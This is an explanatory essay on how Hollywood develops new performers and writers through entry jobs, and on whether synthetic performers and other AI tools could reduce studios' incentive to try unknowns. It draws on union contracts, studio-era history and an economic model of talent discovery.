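# Artificial intelligence and the Hollywood talent pipeline: will studios still develop new performers and writers?

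## How performers and writers have got their start

American film and television companies have found most of their new performers and writers by giving unknown people small, low-paid jobs and offering better ones to those who did well. A new actor gets one line in a police drama, or an aspiring writer spends a season typing up notes for a show's writers, and someone with the power to hire notices how well they do. The studios of the 1930s and 1940s kept young performers on long contracts and trained them in-house, but most people now work from job to job and learn as they go.

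An *entry job* is a paid job that someone without screen credits can realistically get, such as background actor, one-line role, script reader, assistant or staff writer. *Discovery* means learning how good an untried person is by giving them real work. *Development* is broader: it covers what a studio spends to discover newcomers, train them and give them larger jobs. (The industry also speaks of developing a script, which is a separate activity, script development.)

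Two unions and one employers' body negotiate the terms of most of this work. SAG-AFTRA represents screen performers, from background actors to stars, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA), East and West, represents screenwriters. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the major studios and streamers. A producer who has signed a union contract is called a *signatory*, and the contract's minimum pay for a job is called *scale*.

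### The performer's ladder

Background actors have the lowest-level roles, playing non-speaking characters such as jurors and firefighters to fill out a scene. Central Casting, a company that hires them for productions, says in *The Different Types of TV Acting Roles* (2025) that it requires no experience. The union minimum for the work has been $231 a day since July 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).

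The next step up is the co-star or day player, who has a few lines in one or two scenes, such as a barista or a witness. A guest star usually appears in a single episode but has a significant part in its story. Recurring actors come back for several episodes, and series regulars form the main cast, often for years. The lead is the regular around whom the producers build the show. Commercials and voice work are separate from this progression. SAG-AFTRA negotiates separate contracts for them, each with its own AI terms, which it describes in its notices on commercials and on animation (*A.I. for TV Animation*, 2025).

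A background actor can become a principal performer in an afternoon if the production gives them a line, and can then join the union, as Central Casting (2022) explains. SAG-AFTRA accepts three days of background work under a union contract, or one day in a speaking role. Newcomers therefore need union work to join the union, but an exception under the Taft-Hartley Act, an American labour law, lets a company that has signed a union contract hire a non-union performer who has some quality the role requires. SAGindie gives the example of a seven-foot redhead who plays the banjo and speaks Portuguese.

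More people must agree on the casting of larger roles. For small and guest parts, a casting director finds candidates, and the episode's director chooses among them with the showrunner, the writer-producer who runs the series. The director Matthew Penn told the Directors Guild of America's magazine, DGA (2017), that new script pages sometimes arrive the day before shooting, so they have to decide immediately.

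Actors trying out for a series regular role audition first for a casting director, then for the producers and director, according to Backstage's *The 4 Phases of Pilot Testing*. The producers usually send three to five actors per role to a "test", which Backstage's *The Mechanics of Pilot Season, Part 2* describes as two more auditions, one for studio executives and one for network executives. The actor's agent has to negotiate the contract before the test, so the company knows the price before it chooses. The commitment can last seven years if the show is a hit, according to Backstage's *A Guide to the Casting Process*.

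An *option* is a studio's right to keep a performer for later seasons on terms agreed in advance. From July 2027, a producer will have to pay a performer at least five times weekly scale to obtain an option, up from three times, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

### The writer's ladder

Most writers start in jobs that involve little writing. Script readers produce *script coverage*, a summary of a submitted script and a verdict on it, which helps decide who reads the script next. Talent agencies start trainees in the mailroom and later promote them to assistants. Television shows hire production assistants, writers' assistants who take notes, and script coordinators.

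These jobs train the people who hold them and give unknown writers a first reader. Van Robichaux, who has written for *Brooklyn Nine-Nine*, said in TheWrap's *Could AI Kill Off Hollywood's Talent Pipeline?* (2025) that he has an agent only because an assistant read one of his scripts, liked it and alerted the right person. The assistant later became a producer on *The Brutalist*. Robichaux asked what happens to both careers if software does the reading.

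The first real writing job is in a writers' room, the group that plans a season together. Haywood, in *Writers' Room 101*, sets out eight titles:

- Staff writer is the entry level. The job usually guarantees no episode to write and sometimes no screen credit.
- Story editor is, in practice, a second-year writer, who gets at least one episode.
- Executive story editor is a writer in at least the third year.
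- Co-producer, producer and supervising producer still mainly write, but may also sit in on casting and take on other production duties.
- Co-executive producer often runs the room when the showrunner is away.
- Executive producer is the top title, and the showrunner holds it.

Haywood counts executive story editors as mid-level, but the WGA groups them with staff writers and story editors as *lower-level writers*. Most published figures use the WGA's grouping.

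Showrunners choose their writers and, as Filmmaker Magazine's *The Big Transition* describes, decide who writes which episode. They have to negotiate the size of the writers' room with the studio, which limits how many beginners they can take a chance on.

Feature films have no such staff. A screenwriter either writes a script unpaid and tries to sell it, or wins a commission to write one. Agents make the introductions, and producers and executives make the choice. Few writers get this work. According to the same WGA figures, 1,651 of the West branch's members worked as screenwriters in the first nine months of 2024. The work is also slow for beginners. The WGA's *Writers Are Not Keeping Up* (2023) found that a first draft took a median of nine months for writers earning under $150,000 for it, and six months for those earning more. The union attributed much of the difference to demands for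 free rewrites.

### What long seasons did for beginners

Broadcast networks traditionally ordered about 20 episodes of a series and spread the work over ten months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade*. Each episode needed a script, and police and hospital dramas also needed new suspects, witnesses and patients every time. For New York actors, *Law & Order* was close to a rite of passage. In Backstage's *24 Years of 'Law & Order' Employment*, the actor Ari Graynor recalled that she and five young castmates on another production had all appeared in the franchise. Rooney Mara's first job was a guest part in the franchise in 2006.

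That supply of small jobs shrank quickly. Between 2018 and 2023, the average network season fell from 15.4 episodes to 10.2, close to streaming's 9.6, according to Parrot Analytics' *Seasons are getting shorter* (2024). The share of American scripted shows with seasons of more than 20 episodes dropped from 19% to 4.5%. Studios also made fewer pilots, the trial episodes that CinemaBlend describes as a common early credit for actors.

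For writers, the clearest evidence is the number of weeks worked. The WGA's figures for 2021–22 show who lost time:

| Median weeks worked per season | Streaming | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Staff writer | 20 | 29 |
| Story editor | 20 | 35 |
| Executive story editor | 20 | 40 |
| Showrunner | 44 | 42.5 |

Showrunners worked as long on a streaming season as on a network one, while executive story editors worked half as long. This is partly because streamers separated writing from filming, so junior writers had often left before filming began and missed what happens on a set. Some worked in "mini-rooms", small groups that a studio convenes before deciding whether to make a show, where the typical job lasted 14 weeks. The union published these numbers just before contract talks and had a strong incentive to choose unflattering ones. But they describe a season that ended before OpenAI released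 ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI did not cause this part of the decline.

Writers' rooms are smaller in streaming too. WGA East's *Staff Size Guide* (2025) gives a median of nine writers for a one-hour network series and seven for a streaming one; for half-hour shows, the medians are twelve and eight. Nine writers can each write two episodes of a 22-episode season, but seven writers on an eight-episode season get about one each, and the showrunner usually takes more than one.

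Longer gaps between seasons have also slowed promotion. Haywood's ideal is one new title per season, but the average gap between seasons of scripted streaming originals grew from 12 months in 2020 to 21 in 2025, according to Ampere Analysis research in TV Technology's *Average Time Between Seasons for Original Streaming Series Doubles*. A staff writer needs seven promotions to become an executive producer. Earning one each season on the same show would take seven years at the 2020 pace and a little over twelve at the 2025 pace. Many writers change shows to avoid the wait, if they can find another one.

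Short seasons had not cut the number of junior writing jobs by 2022–23, because the streaming boom kept the number of series high. The WGA counted 795 lower-level jobs in 2018–19 and 824 in 2022–23. Before the number of jobs fell, the jobs themselves became shorter and gave junior writers a smaller share of the scripts and less time on set.

The WGA won minimum staffing rules after its 2023 strike. Once a studio has ordered a season, it must hire at least three writers for six episodes or fewer, five for seven to twelve, and six for longer orders. Many streaming and pay-TV series must also employ two writers besides the showrunner for up to 20 weeks of filming, and the showrunner may divide those weeks among several people. *On-Set Contributions*, an article in the WGA West's magazine *Written By*, presents this as a way to give more writers production experience.

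The rules help beginners less than the totals suggest. The minimum for a first-season mini-room is three writer-producers, who rank as co-producer or higher, so a studio can meet it without hiring any lower-level writers. Most rooms are larger, with streaming medians of seven or eight writers.

A few shows have gone back towards the older model. HBO Max's hospital drama *The Pitt* makes 15 episodes a season at $4–5 million each, while an episode of *House of the Dragon* typically costs more than $20 million, according to TVLine's *Why The Pitt Runs For 15 Episodes Per Season*. *The Pitt* also returned within a year.

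### Careers, credit by credit

Valerie Chu, a writer on *The Pitt*, spent years on the lower rungs. Final Draft's *Rising Through the Ranks* followed her up to 2019:

1. While studying screenwriting at the University of Southern California, she interned in three writers' offices and on two productions.
2. An internship on *Nashville* became a job as a writers' production assistant, which she started two days after graduating.
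3. In her second year there she became the showrunner's assistant, and in the show's last season she wrote an episode.
4. She then assisted showrunners on *Sleepy Hollow*, *Designated Survivor*, *Queen Sugar* and *Better Call Saul*. The *Queen Sugar* job came from a *Nashville* colleague who wanted to give her another chance to write.

Chu was 28 when that profile appeared. She did not join a writing staff until *The Pitt*, which first aired in January 2025. She told the Motion Picture Association's *Inside the Creative Engine of "The Pitt"* that she had thought she might never get a staff job. StationLM's *The Pitt Podcast*, a summary of the show's podcast, lists her later title as executive story editor.

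Ariel Karlin rose faster by staying with one show. She was the writers' assistant on the first season of *Hacks* in 2020, a staff writer on the second and an executive story editor by the fourth, according to Written By's *Ariel Karlin is Moving on Up*. She was still out of work for more than a year between the third and fourth seasons, a period that included the strike. She had known one of the show's creators since 2008.

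A performer can work for years before joining a show's main cast. The Ankler's *The Squeeze* lists the actor Richard Robichaux's parts in *Law & Order*, *Boyhood* (2014) and *Ocean's Eight* (2018) before he became a series regular on Disney+'s *Big Shot* in autumn 2019. The article appeared in a series about people struggling to make a living in entertainment, and Robichaux describes himself as a "middle-class actor".

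All of these people broke into the industry, which is why someone wrote about them. Chu says she knows many talented writers who have not, which she attributes to timing and access.

### Synthetic performers and digital replicas

Generative AI enters this system in two forms. A *digital replica* is a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. A *synthetic performer* is an AI-generated character that looks human but is not a recognisable copy of anyone. The best-known example is the "actress" Tilly Norwood.

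Different union rules apply to synthetic performers and digital replicas. Under the 2026 actors' agreement, a "Synthetic" gives the clear impression of being human, but resembles no identifiable performer, has no human voice behind it and fills a role for which the producer has hired no human. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that a character voiced by a live actor falls outside this category. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said Synthetics and replicas differ very little in what they can do. The main difference is that a replica is based on a union performer, who must consent and be paid.

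Either could take a job from a newcomer. How likely that is depends on the job's *exposure*, meaning how far AI can do its tasks at acceptable quality and cost. A background role and a season-long lead may have very different exposure.

### Three questions about the way in

Whether the way in is closing depends on three things, and they can move in different directions.

**Do studios still hire newcomers?** The natural measure is the *newcomer share*, the fraction of a year's credited jobs that go to people with no earlier credit of that kind, considered alongside the number of jobs. In the strike-shortened 2023–24 season, lower-level television writing jobs fell to 446, but their share of all writing jobs slipped only from 26% to 25%. This suggests that the industry was making less, with little sign that it had turned against beginners in particular. The answer would be yes only if both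 the newcomer share and the number of entry jobs held near their late-2010s levels, and no if both stayed well below those levels for several years after the strikes.

Hiring figures alone can't show whether studios still train and promote newcomers. A studio that hired a new staff writer every season and promoted none would still have a high share of newcomers. Studios are still developing people if most staff writers reach co-producer within several years and day players go on to guest and recurring roles, but not if newcomers repeat the same title or disappear after one job. The WGA has started a training programme for writers between story editor and co-producer, which more than 100 members attended, according to Written By. It covers production and post-production, which writers used to learn on the job, though a union might offer such a course in good times too.

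**Can newcomers build careers without studios?** Scott Mann, whose company Flawless AI makes visual-effects software, argued in TheWrap's 2025 article that AI tools will let beginners make films from the outset and so change what "entry-level" means. Another possible route is *micro-dramas*, serials made for phones in episodes of a minute or two. The answer is yes only if a substantial number of people with no studio credits can earn a living from such work for years, without a studio having to notice it first. Even when an AMPTP company makes a micro-drama, the actors' agreement currently leaves rates open to negotiation, so a newcomer can have a screen job without being guaranteed scale, the union minimum.

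## Why a studio pays to try unknown people

Whether studios keep hiring newcomers depends partly on what a studio gains from discovering one. A studio that gives an unknown a real part gets a weaker film if the performance is poor. If the performance is good, every other studio can see that too, and the first studio must bid against them for that person's next job. The economist Marko Terviö has modelled this problem, and adding a synthetic performer to his model shows how AI could displace newcomers who are still worth trying.

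### Why the discoverer loses the gain

Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, assumes that talent is specific to one industry and can be seen only on the job. In the model, once a person has done the job, every employer knows how good they are. Workers cannot afford to pay for their own trial and cannot commit to staying afterwards at an agreed wage.

On these assumptions, employers compete for a proven star until the star's pay equals the extra value the star brings. The employer that ran the trial gains no advantage over its rivals, so it values a newcomer only for the work done in the first job. Employers therefore keep hiring veterans who are slightly better than the average newcomer, even though some of the newcomers they turn away would have been far better. Terviö calls these veterans mediocre because they are competent but not good enough to justify keeping a newcomer out.

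When studios try fewer people, they also discover fewer stars, which raises the pay of existing stars. Studios could easily mistake this shortage of trials for a shortage of talent. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Autor (2026) asks how much of the scarcity of talent is due to too little discovery.

The best direct test of the model comes from football. Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, used four decades of results to estimate how good English managers had proved by the time a new club hired them. More than a fifth of the experienced managers were worse than the average recent novice. About 40% fell below the cut-off that would have produced the best managers in the long run. Replacing that 40% with novices would have raised average ability by a modest tenth of a standard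 deviation. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?*, Peeters attributes this to clubs wanting certainty, for instance when they are trying to avoid relegation. A studio with a lot of money in one film has a similar reason for caution, besides the fear that a rival will hire its discovery.

### A worked example

Suppose that talent is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a performer's talent equals the value of their work in one period, such as a season or a film. The average newcomer's work is then worth 0.5 per period. Suppose also that the first job reveals a newcomer's talent exactly, and that anyone the industry keeps works for 10 more periods. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

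Under free agency, performers can sell their work on each job to the highest bidder. Studios keep anyone with talent above 0.5, because that person is more talented than the average newcomer. Half of all newcomers are kept and each works 10 more periods, so there are five veterans for every newcomer. Newcomers hold one in six jobs (17%), and average talent across all jobs is 0.71.

Someone who owned every studio would be more demanding, because they would keep the gain from each discovery. Call the best cut-off A. Replacing a veteran of talent A with a newcomer costs A − 0.5 in the first period. The newcomer turns out to be better than the veteran with probability 1 − A. Those who do are better by (1 − A)/2 on average, and they stay for 10 periods. The best cut-off is the point at which the cost equals the expected gain:

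A − 0.5 = 10(1 − A)²/2

This gives a cut-off of about 0.77. Only 23% of newcomers pass, so newcomers hold 30% of the jobs, and average talent rises to 0.77. Performers with talent between 0.5 and 0.77 are mediocre in Terviö's sense.

An industry that was good at discovering talent would therefore seem harsh to the people working in it, because it would try many newcomers and drop three-quarters of them. A newcomer who disappears from career data after one job may have had a fair trial. The worrying pattern is a low share of newcomers combined with long careers for people who are only adequate.

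### Adding a synthetic performer

Terviö's article does not cover synthetic performers, so the following extension of the example is not one of its results. Suppose a studio can fill a part with a synthetic performer that, after costs, is worth as much to the studio as a human of talent *s* on a newcomer's pay.

If *s* is below 0.5, the studio still prefers the newcomer. Above 0.5, a studio without an option prefers the synthetic, because the newcomer is worth only 0.5 to it and any later gain goes elsewhere. For the industry as a whole, a trial pays as long as *s* − 0.5 is less than 10(1 − *s*)²/2. This is the earlier equation with *s* in place of A, so the limit is again 0.77. Between 0.5 and 0.77, studios without an option stop trying newcomers even though the trials would pay for the industry.

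An option to keep a successful newcomer for *k* more periods on a newcomer's pay can restore the studio's incentive. Its expected gain is then k(1 − s)²/2, so the trial is worth its cost to the studio if *k* is at least 2(s − 0.5)/(1 − s)².

| Value of the synthetic (*s*) | Cost of one trial | Gain to the whole industry | Option needed (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
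| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 8 |

With a synthetic at 0.60, a trial brings the industry eight times what it costs, and a short option is enough to make a studio pay for it. At 0.70, the option has to be more than three times as long. A better synthetic makes each trial more expensive and reduces the gain from it, so a contract that protects newcomers now may stop protecting them when the software improves.

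In the example, proven performers retire after 10 periods and nobody replaces them, so synthetics eventually hold every job and the average value of the work settles at *s*. If *s* is 0.60, that is lower than the 0.71 the industry had before synthetics existed, even though each studio made the profitable choice at every step. Real casting would be less absolute, because *s* will differ greatly between a background juror and the lead of a drama.

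A studio's incentive to try unknown people is weakest for entry jobs. When it hires a day player, it buys a day's work and has no claim on what that person does next. It gives a newcomer a one-line part as a barista because newcomers are cheap and good enough, and any discovery of talent is incidental. The studio would therefore use software instead if that were even a slightly better deal. The same reasoning applies to a writer's first staff job, though the model also omits the training the writer would lose.

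### Seven-year contracts in the studio era

Hollywood once came fairly close to the arrangement that works best in Terviö's model. By 1930, fixed-term contracts usually covered stock players, who took whatever parts the studio needed to fill, as well as featured players and most stars, according to Harvard Business Reports (1930). In December 1931 the studios also agreed not to hire each other's contracted talent without permission. This agreement removed the rival bidders who cause the problem in the model, to the performers' disadvantage.

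Hanssen and Raskovich (2015), in *The Property Rights Theory of Vertical Relations*, write that the contracts typically ran for seven years, with pay fixed in advance. The studio could cancel every three or six months, but the performer could not leave. Humphrey Bogart's 1935 contract with Warner Bros. paid $550 a week for the first six months and $50 more after each renewal. Stahl (2014), in *Employee in a Cage?*, points out that studios profited most from such contracts when an actor became popular. The studio got a much bigger draw for a small raise, and could also lend the star to another studio at a profit.

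If holding the rights to a performer's future work makes a studio more willing to experiment, contract players should have had more chances to prove themselves. Hanssen and Raskovich matched lists of contract players from 1932 to 1942 against film credits. Actors averaged 3.7 credited roles in a year under contract and 0.7 in a year without one. Because more talented actors may have won more contracts, Hanssen and Raskovich also compared the same actors with and without a contract. The difference was still about 2.2 roles a year.

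Some of those roles may only reflect convenience, since a studio making 40 or 50 films a year saves time by using people it already employs. To separate convenience from discovery, Hanssen and Raskovich looked at 74 contract players who reached an annual list of the ten biggest box-office stars. After that, a studio had little left to learn about them, and they played 1.5 to 2 fewer credited roles a year. Among 24 later stars, born in the 1930s, the drop was about a tenth as large. The contract players had played an average of 31 roles before first making the list, compared with 9.5 for the later stars.

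Bogart's career is an example of this experimenting. Under his first Warner contract, he played 32 roles in six years across 16 genres, including westerns, horror and science fiction. *High Sierra* and *The Maltese Falcon* then made him a star, and under his second contract he played ten roles in five years across ten genres.

Repeated chances matter because one bad performance is weak evidence of an actor's ability. Suppose that 30% of newcomers could carry a leading role, that a capable one succeeds half the time, and that the others always fail. After one failure, the chance that the actor is capable falls to 18%, and after two it falls to 10%. A studio hiring for a single film would rather hire another newcomer, whose chance is still 30%. A studio with years left on the actor's contract has more reason to try again, because it will keep the benefit if the next attempt works. *Does Vertical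 Integration Spur Investment?* (Hanssen and Raskovich, 2020) opens with the director Richard Brooks recalling that MGM gave him "opportunity after opportunity", whereas later filmmakers might get one shot. In Backstage's *The Way We Were*, the actress Marsha Hunt similarly complained that she would see brilliant work by a new actor, watch for them afterwards and never see them again.

This is good evidence that studios invest more in people whose later work they control. It is weaker evidence about the newcomer share, because it mostly measures how many chances each actor got. A studio that keeps giving parts to its contract players has fewer left for newcomers. The comparison with later decades also overstates the change, because the study counts only feature films, and from the 1950s many actors learned their trade in television.

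### How the contracts ended

Olivia de Havilland signed with Warner in April 1936 for one year, and the studio had options to extend the contract for six more years, one year at a time. When she refused a part, Warner suspended her without pay and added the lost time to the end of the contract. By May 1943, it claimed she still owed about 25 weeks. California law limits such contracts to seven years, which Warner argued meant seven years of actual work. In December 1944, an appeal court ruled that it meant seven calendar years and that a worker could not waive this limit by contract. FindLaw reproduces the opinion as *De Haviland v. Warner Bros. Pictures, Inc*.

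The court reasoned that as people become more skilled, they should have "a reasonable opportunity to move upwards" and to earn the most they can. This conflicts directly with the studios' interest in discovery, because a performer who can do that takes the gain that would have repaid the studio for its failed trials. Record companies, which also spend heavily on unknowns, faced a similar ruling in 1979. In 1987 their trade association obtained an exemption from the seven-year rule for contracts with recording artists, according to Stahl.

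The ruling immediately gave actors more bargaining power. Modern Screen's *It Takes Guts* (1945) told film fans that studios no longer sat "so pretty", because time on suspension now counted towards the seven years. Bogart's next contract, signed in December 1946, required one Warner film a year and left him free to work elsewhere.

But judging by the model, the ruling alone should not have done much damage to discovery. The actor David Niven wrote that before the ruling, some people spent 12 or 14 years working off a seven-year contract. In the worked example, where a period lasts a year, that is long enough to cover a performer's whole career. Cutting the contract to one trial year and six option years lowers a studio's best cut-off from 0.77 to 0.73 and the newcomer share from 30% to 27%. Seven-year contracts were still legal, and some studios went on using long ones. A court declared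 the actor James Garner's contract with Warner over only as of March 1960, according to Judge Fourt's opinion in the case.

Other changes must have mattered more. *Vertical Integration during the Hollywood Studio Era* (Hanssen, 2010) examines the Supreme Court's 1948 *Paramount* decision, which forced the big studios to sell their cinema chains. A studio that had made a new star then had to negotiate with independent cinemas, which could take part of the profit. Studio profits also fell from a record $120 million to $33.6 million in three years, according to *The Hollywood Studio System, 1946-1949*, and the studios responded by cutting the running costs of their lots while making almost as many films. The book chapter *Disintegrating* adds the rise of television and changes in the tax code. By 1945, before most of these changes, only 261 of the Screen Actors Guild's 1,054 featured members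 were under exclusive contract to a major studio.

The history supports the model's account of incentives, but it does not show that free agency alone destroyed the contract system. Profits fell and a new medium emerged in the same few years, much as a production slump and generative AI have coincided in the 2020s.

### What options cover today

The closest modern equivalent is the series regular's option, which commits the performer for up to seven years. At one season a year, that is a trial season and six option seasons, the same structure as de Havilland's contract. In the worked example, it would keep human trials worthwhile until a synthetic performer was worth about 0.73.

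That protection has shrunk because seasons are further apart. Streaming seasons averaged 21 months apart in 2025. At that rate, seven years cover only four seasons, so a studio gets three option seasons instead of six. In the example, the limit falls from 0.73 to 0.67. The option is also worthless if the show is cancelled, and it is becoming more expensive to get under the 2026 actors' agreement.

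Film studios sign some newcomers to multi-picture deals. Sean Connery had few film credits when he signed for five pictures as James Bond, and Arnold Schwarzenegger was a novice when he signed for six. Marvel Studios has often cast unknown or struggling actors as superheroes for fairly low pay, expecting the films to make them stars. These deals resemble the old studio contracts, but Hanssen and Raskovich point out that the old studios could put an actor who had failed into another kind of film, while a modern deal is usually tied to one series. If the first film flops, there is no sequel and the newcomer gets no second chance. *The Golden Compass* had no sequel because it flopped.

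Both arrangements also come late in a career. They reward a studio for taking a chance on an unfamiliar lead or series regular, but they don't help background actors or day players, and many future leads used to start in those jobs. In Hanssen and Raskovich's data, 84% of the actors who played leads in the studio era had begun with uncredited parts, compared with 20% afterwards. Starting at the bottom has therefore been less essential for decades, at least in films, so the loss of background work might harm the supply of stars less than it would have in 1940.

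### Cheaper ways to discover talent

The model may exaggerate the problem if studios can also learn how good someone is from an audition, without giving them a paid part. If auditions could reliably remove the weaker half of newcomers, those who remained would be worth 0.75 on average, and a synthetic would have to beat that instead of 0.5. But auditions are not that reliable. RKO's report on Fred Astaire's screen test allegedly read "Can't sing. Can't act. Can dance a little." Marlon Brando's test for *A Streetcar Named Desire* was apparently so poor that the producer needed persuading, although Brando had already been a hit in the part on Broadway.

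Small jobs with public results may be more informative. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and gave each a public evaluation, either brief or detailed. Being hired and getting a more detailed evaluation each improved workers' chances of later work. On plausible assumptions, the benefit to the market exceeded the experiment's cost. This suggests cheap trials can reveal useful talent. It also supports Terviö, because an outside researcher had to pay for trials that employers had not thought worthwhile. Online video might do the same for actors, though a popular short clip is weaker evidence of whether someone can sustain a role over a long shoot.

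Newcomers can also pay for their own discovery. In the worked example with a synthetic worth 0.70, a newcomer could offer the studio 0.20 to cover the cost of the trial, in return for later earnings worth 0.45 on average, but seven in ten would get nothing back. Most beginners cannot afford that bet, and union scale prevents them from making it by accepting lower pay. In the studio era, studios paid contract players to attend lessons in acting, singing and fencing. Actors have since taken over some of the cost. Those who can raise the money may make their own film.

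Finally, AI could make production cheap enough to allow many more trials. If a newcomer can prove themselves in a production a tenth of the size and go on to larger ones, a trial costs a tenth as much. With a synthetic worth 0.70, the option needed to justify a trial falls from 4.4 periods to less than half a period. But a studio with no option still loses a little on each trial and gains nothing later. Cheap production helps most where the producer has some claim on the newcomer's next job, or where the newcomer is the producer.

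Digital cameras and editing offer a precedent. By making films cheaper, they helped the number of American feature films rise sharply in the two decades before 2011, and the number of credited actors rose too. But according to Hanssen and Raskovich's figures, the average credited actor still had about as many credited roles a year as in the mid-1950s.

### A star who cannot leave

Another reason for a studio to like synthetic performers is that one it owns cannot move to a rival or ask for a raise.

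Producers have wanted to keep actors' pay down for as long as there have been film stars. Early American films did not name their actors, so fans wrote to the production companies to ask who they were. The companies hid the letters from the actors, fearing they would ask for more money. The practice lasted until 1910, when the producer Carl Laemmle lured away Florence Lawrence, known until then only as the "Biograph girl", with higher pay and a publicity campaign under her own name.

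Hanssen and Raskovich note that even when a studio owns a character, a human actor who suits the role perfectly can demand a large share of the value of any sequel, because audiences will not readily accept a replacement. Daniel Radcliffe's first contract covered only two *Harry Potter* films, which in hindsight left the producers badly exposed to such demands.

The worked example illustrates how strong this motive could be. Suppose that a new synthetic character's popularity is as hard to predict as a newcomer's talent, and that a successful character also lasts for 10 more periods. A studio that owns its characters can drop the failures and keep the full value of the successes, so it averages 0.77 per job before any extra costs. With human performers under free agency, it keeps only 0.5, because the rest goes to rising pay. The studio would therefore prefer synthetics even if they cost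 0.27 more per job than human newcomers, so it might start experimenting with synthetic stars while the average one was still clearly worse value than an unknown actor.

All of this depends on audiences becoming attached to synthetic characters, the law stopping rivals from making close imitations, and the studio owning the characters it uses. A studio that rents a popular synthetic character from an outside company is in much the same position as one that hires a human star, since the owner can raise the price for the sequel.

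## Counting the newcomers who get work

If studios are giving fewer chances to unknown people, this should be visible in screen credits. Anyone with a complete list of credits could look up the earlier work of each person credited on a year's productions and calculate four measures of entry.

| Measure | Calculation | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of first credits | People whose earliest credit of that kind falls in the year | Uncredited extras |
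| Newcomer share | First credits divided by all credited jobs in the year | Small jobs that reach the database late |
| Second credit within three years | Share of one year's newcomers who get another credit of that kind within three years | Non-union work |
| Years from first credit to a regular or lead job | Years until a set fraction of one year's newcomers, such as 3%, have had such a job | Recent entrants, whose careers are unfinished |

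The main source for all four is IMDb, a public database of film and television credits. The writers' and actors' unions also keep records of their members' work. These records cover fewer people but can include pay and exact job titles.

Counting newcomers requires deciding what qualifies as a first credit. For performers, a sensible choice is a speaking part in a film or scripted series, and for writers, a staff job or a script credit. Under those rules, a pop star's first acting role counts, so the total includes some people who were already well known.

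The first two measures should be read together, because a slump in production affects them differently from a change in whom studios hire. Suppose that studios fill 1,000 speaking parts in a year and newcomers get 200 of them. If production falls by 42% and studios hire in the same proportions as before, newcomers get 116 parts, which is 84 fewer but still a 20% share. Suppose instead that production holds steady but software takes over 150 one-line parts, 100 of which would have gone to newcomers. Newcomers then get 100 of the remaining 850 parts, or about 12%.

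### What credits miss

Productions rarely credit background actors, so a studio could replace whole crowds with synthetic performers without changing any of the four measures. The loss would appear only in payroll records. The missing credits also make some experienced people look new, since an actor who has worked as an extra for five years gets a "first credit" with their first line.

Non-union work causes a similar problem. A beginner who makes three non-union micro-dramas and then gets a line in a network series appears in union records only at the fourth job. IMDb may list the earlier ones, but small productions have less reason to keep their entries complete. If beginners are moving into non-union work, they will disappear from union records after one job even though they are still acting.

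Late entries to the database distort figures for the most recent years, the years that matter for judging AI's effect. Suppose a year had 10,000 credited jobs, 2,000 of them first credits. If the database is still missing 500 of those jobs, including 300 first credits, the newcomer share comes out at 17.9% instead of 20%. A fair comparison uses dated copies of the database, comparing the 2025 figures as of the end of 2026 with the 2019 figures as of the end of 2020.

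The third measure takes three years to complete for each group of newcomers. People who got their first credit in 2023 will complete their three years at the end of 2026, but the 2023 strikes reduced both their first jobs and their chances of a second. The first group to start after the strikes will not have a full result until the end of 2027.

The fourth measure is easy to get badly wrong because recent newcomers have had less time to be promoted. Suppose 10% of each year's intake are eventually promoted to series regular or lead, spread evenly over the ten years after their first credit. If an analyst at the end of 2026 averages the waiting times of everyone promoted so far, the result is 5.5 years for the 2016 intake and 2.5 years for the 2022 intake. Promotion seems about twice as fast for the later group only because its slower members have not been promoted yet. Measuring how long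 it took for 3% of each intake to be promoted correctly gives three years for both. This method also counts the newcomers who are never promoted.

Researchers sometimes filter credit data in ways that would exclude most newcomers. *Leading by the Nodes* (2024), a survey of film-industry datasets and network studies, describes one study that kept 3,006 films with at least 25,000 IMDb user votes each, and another that kept only the ten top-billed actors. These limits are reasonable for studying awards or box office, but most first jobs are further down the cast list or in films that few people have rated.

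### Measures that nobody publishes

Nobody appears to publish any of the four measures regularly for American performers or writers, though not for lack of data. *Behind-the-Scenes Hollywood Jobs for Women Have Regressed Since 2019, Study Finds* (Seitz, 2026) reports on a study of 9,200 films and scripted television seasons from 2019 to 2025 by the advocacy groups WIF (Women in Film) and ReFrame. The study's headline results concern women's share of jobs, which fell, for example, from 10% to 6% among directors of high-budget cinema releases. Researchers could also use a dataset of that size to calculate the share of newcomers for every year since 2019 if they checked each person's earlier credits.

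The WGA comes even closer to publishing a count of newcomers. Its *Inclusion & Equity Report 2025* (2025) breaks down the writers who joined the union in each year from 2020 to 2024 by sex and ethnicity. In 2024, for example, 45.6% of new members were women. But the report gives only percentages, not the number of writers who joined, which would be the best available stand-in for a count of writers' first credits.

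For performers, the nearest equivalent might be a yearly total of non-union hires under the Taft-Hartley exception. Producers report these hires to SAG-AFTRA, but the union does not seem to release a total.

If someone does start publishing a newcomer share, a single year's change will mean little for small groups. *Boxed In* (Lauzen, 2026), an annual count of women in American television that began in 1997, found that women's share of the creators of streaming series rose from 27% to 36% and then fell to 24% over three successive seasons. The newcomer share among a few hundred series creators or leads could swing just as widely for no lasting reason, so establishing a trend would take three or four seasons.

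### Most acting careers last one year

The best baseline for performers predates generative AI. *Quantifying and predicting success in show business* (Williams, Lacasa and Latora, 2019) uses IMDb records, as of 16 January 2016, for 1,512,472 actors and 896,029 actresses, with careers going back to 1888. It counts each person's credited acting jobs in each year, giving a one-line part the same weight as a lead.

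About 69% of the actors and 68% of the actresses had credits in only one calendar year. Such short careers were therefore normal long before software could generate performers, so a report that most of today's newcomers get no more work after their first job would not by itself be evidence of a change.

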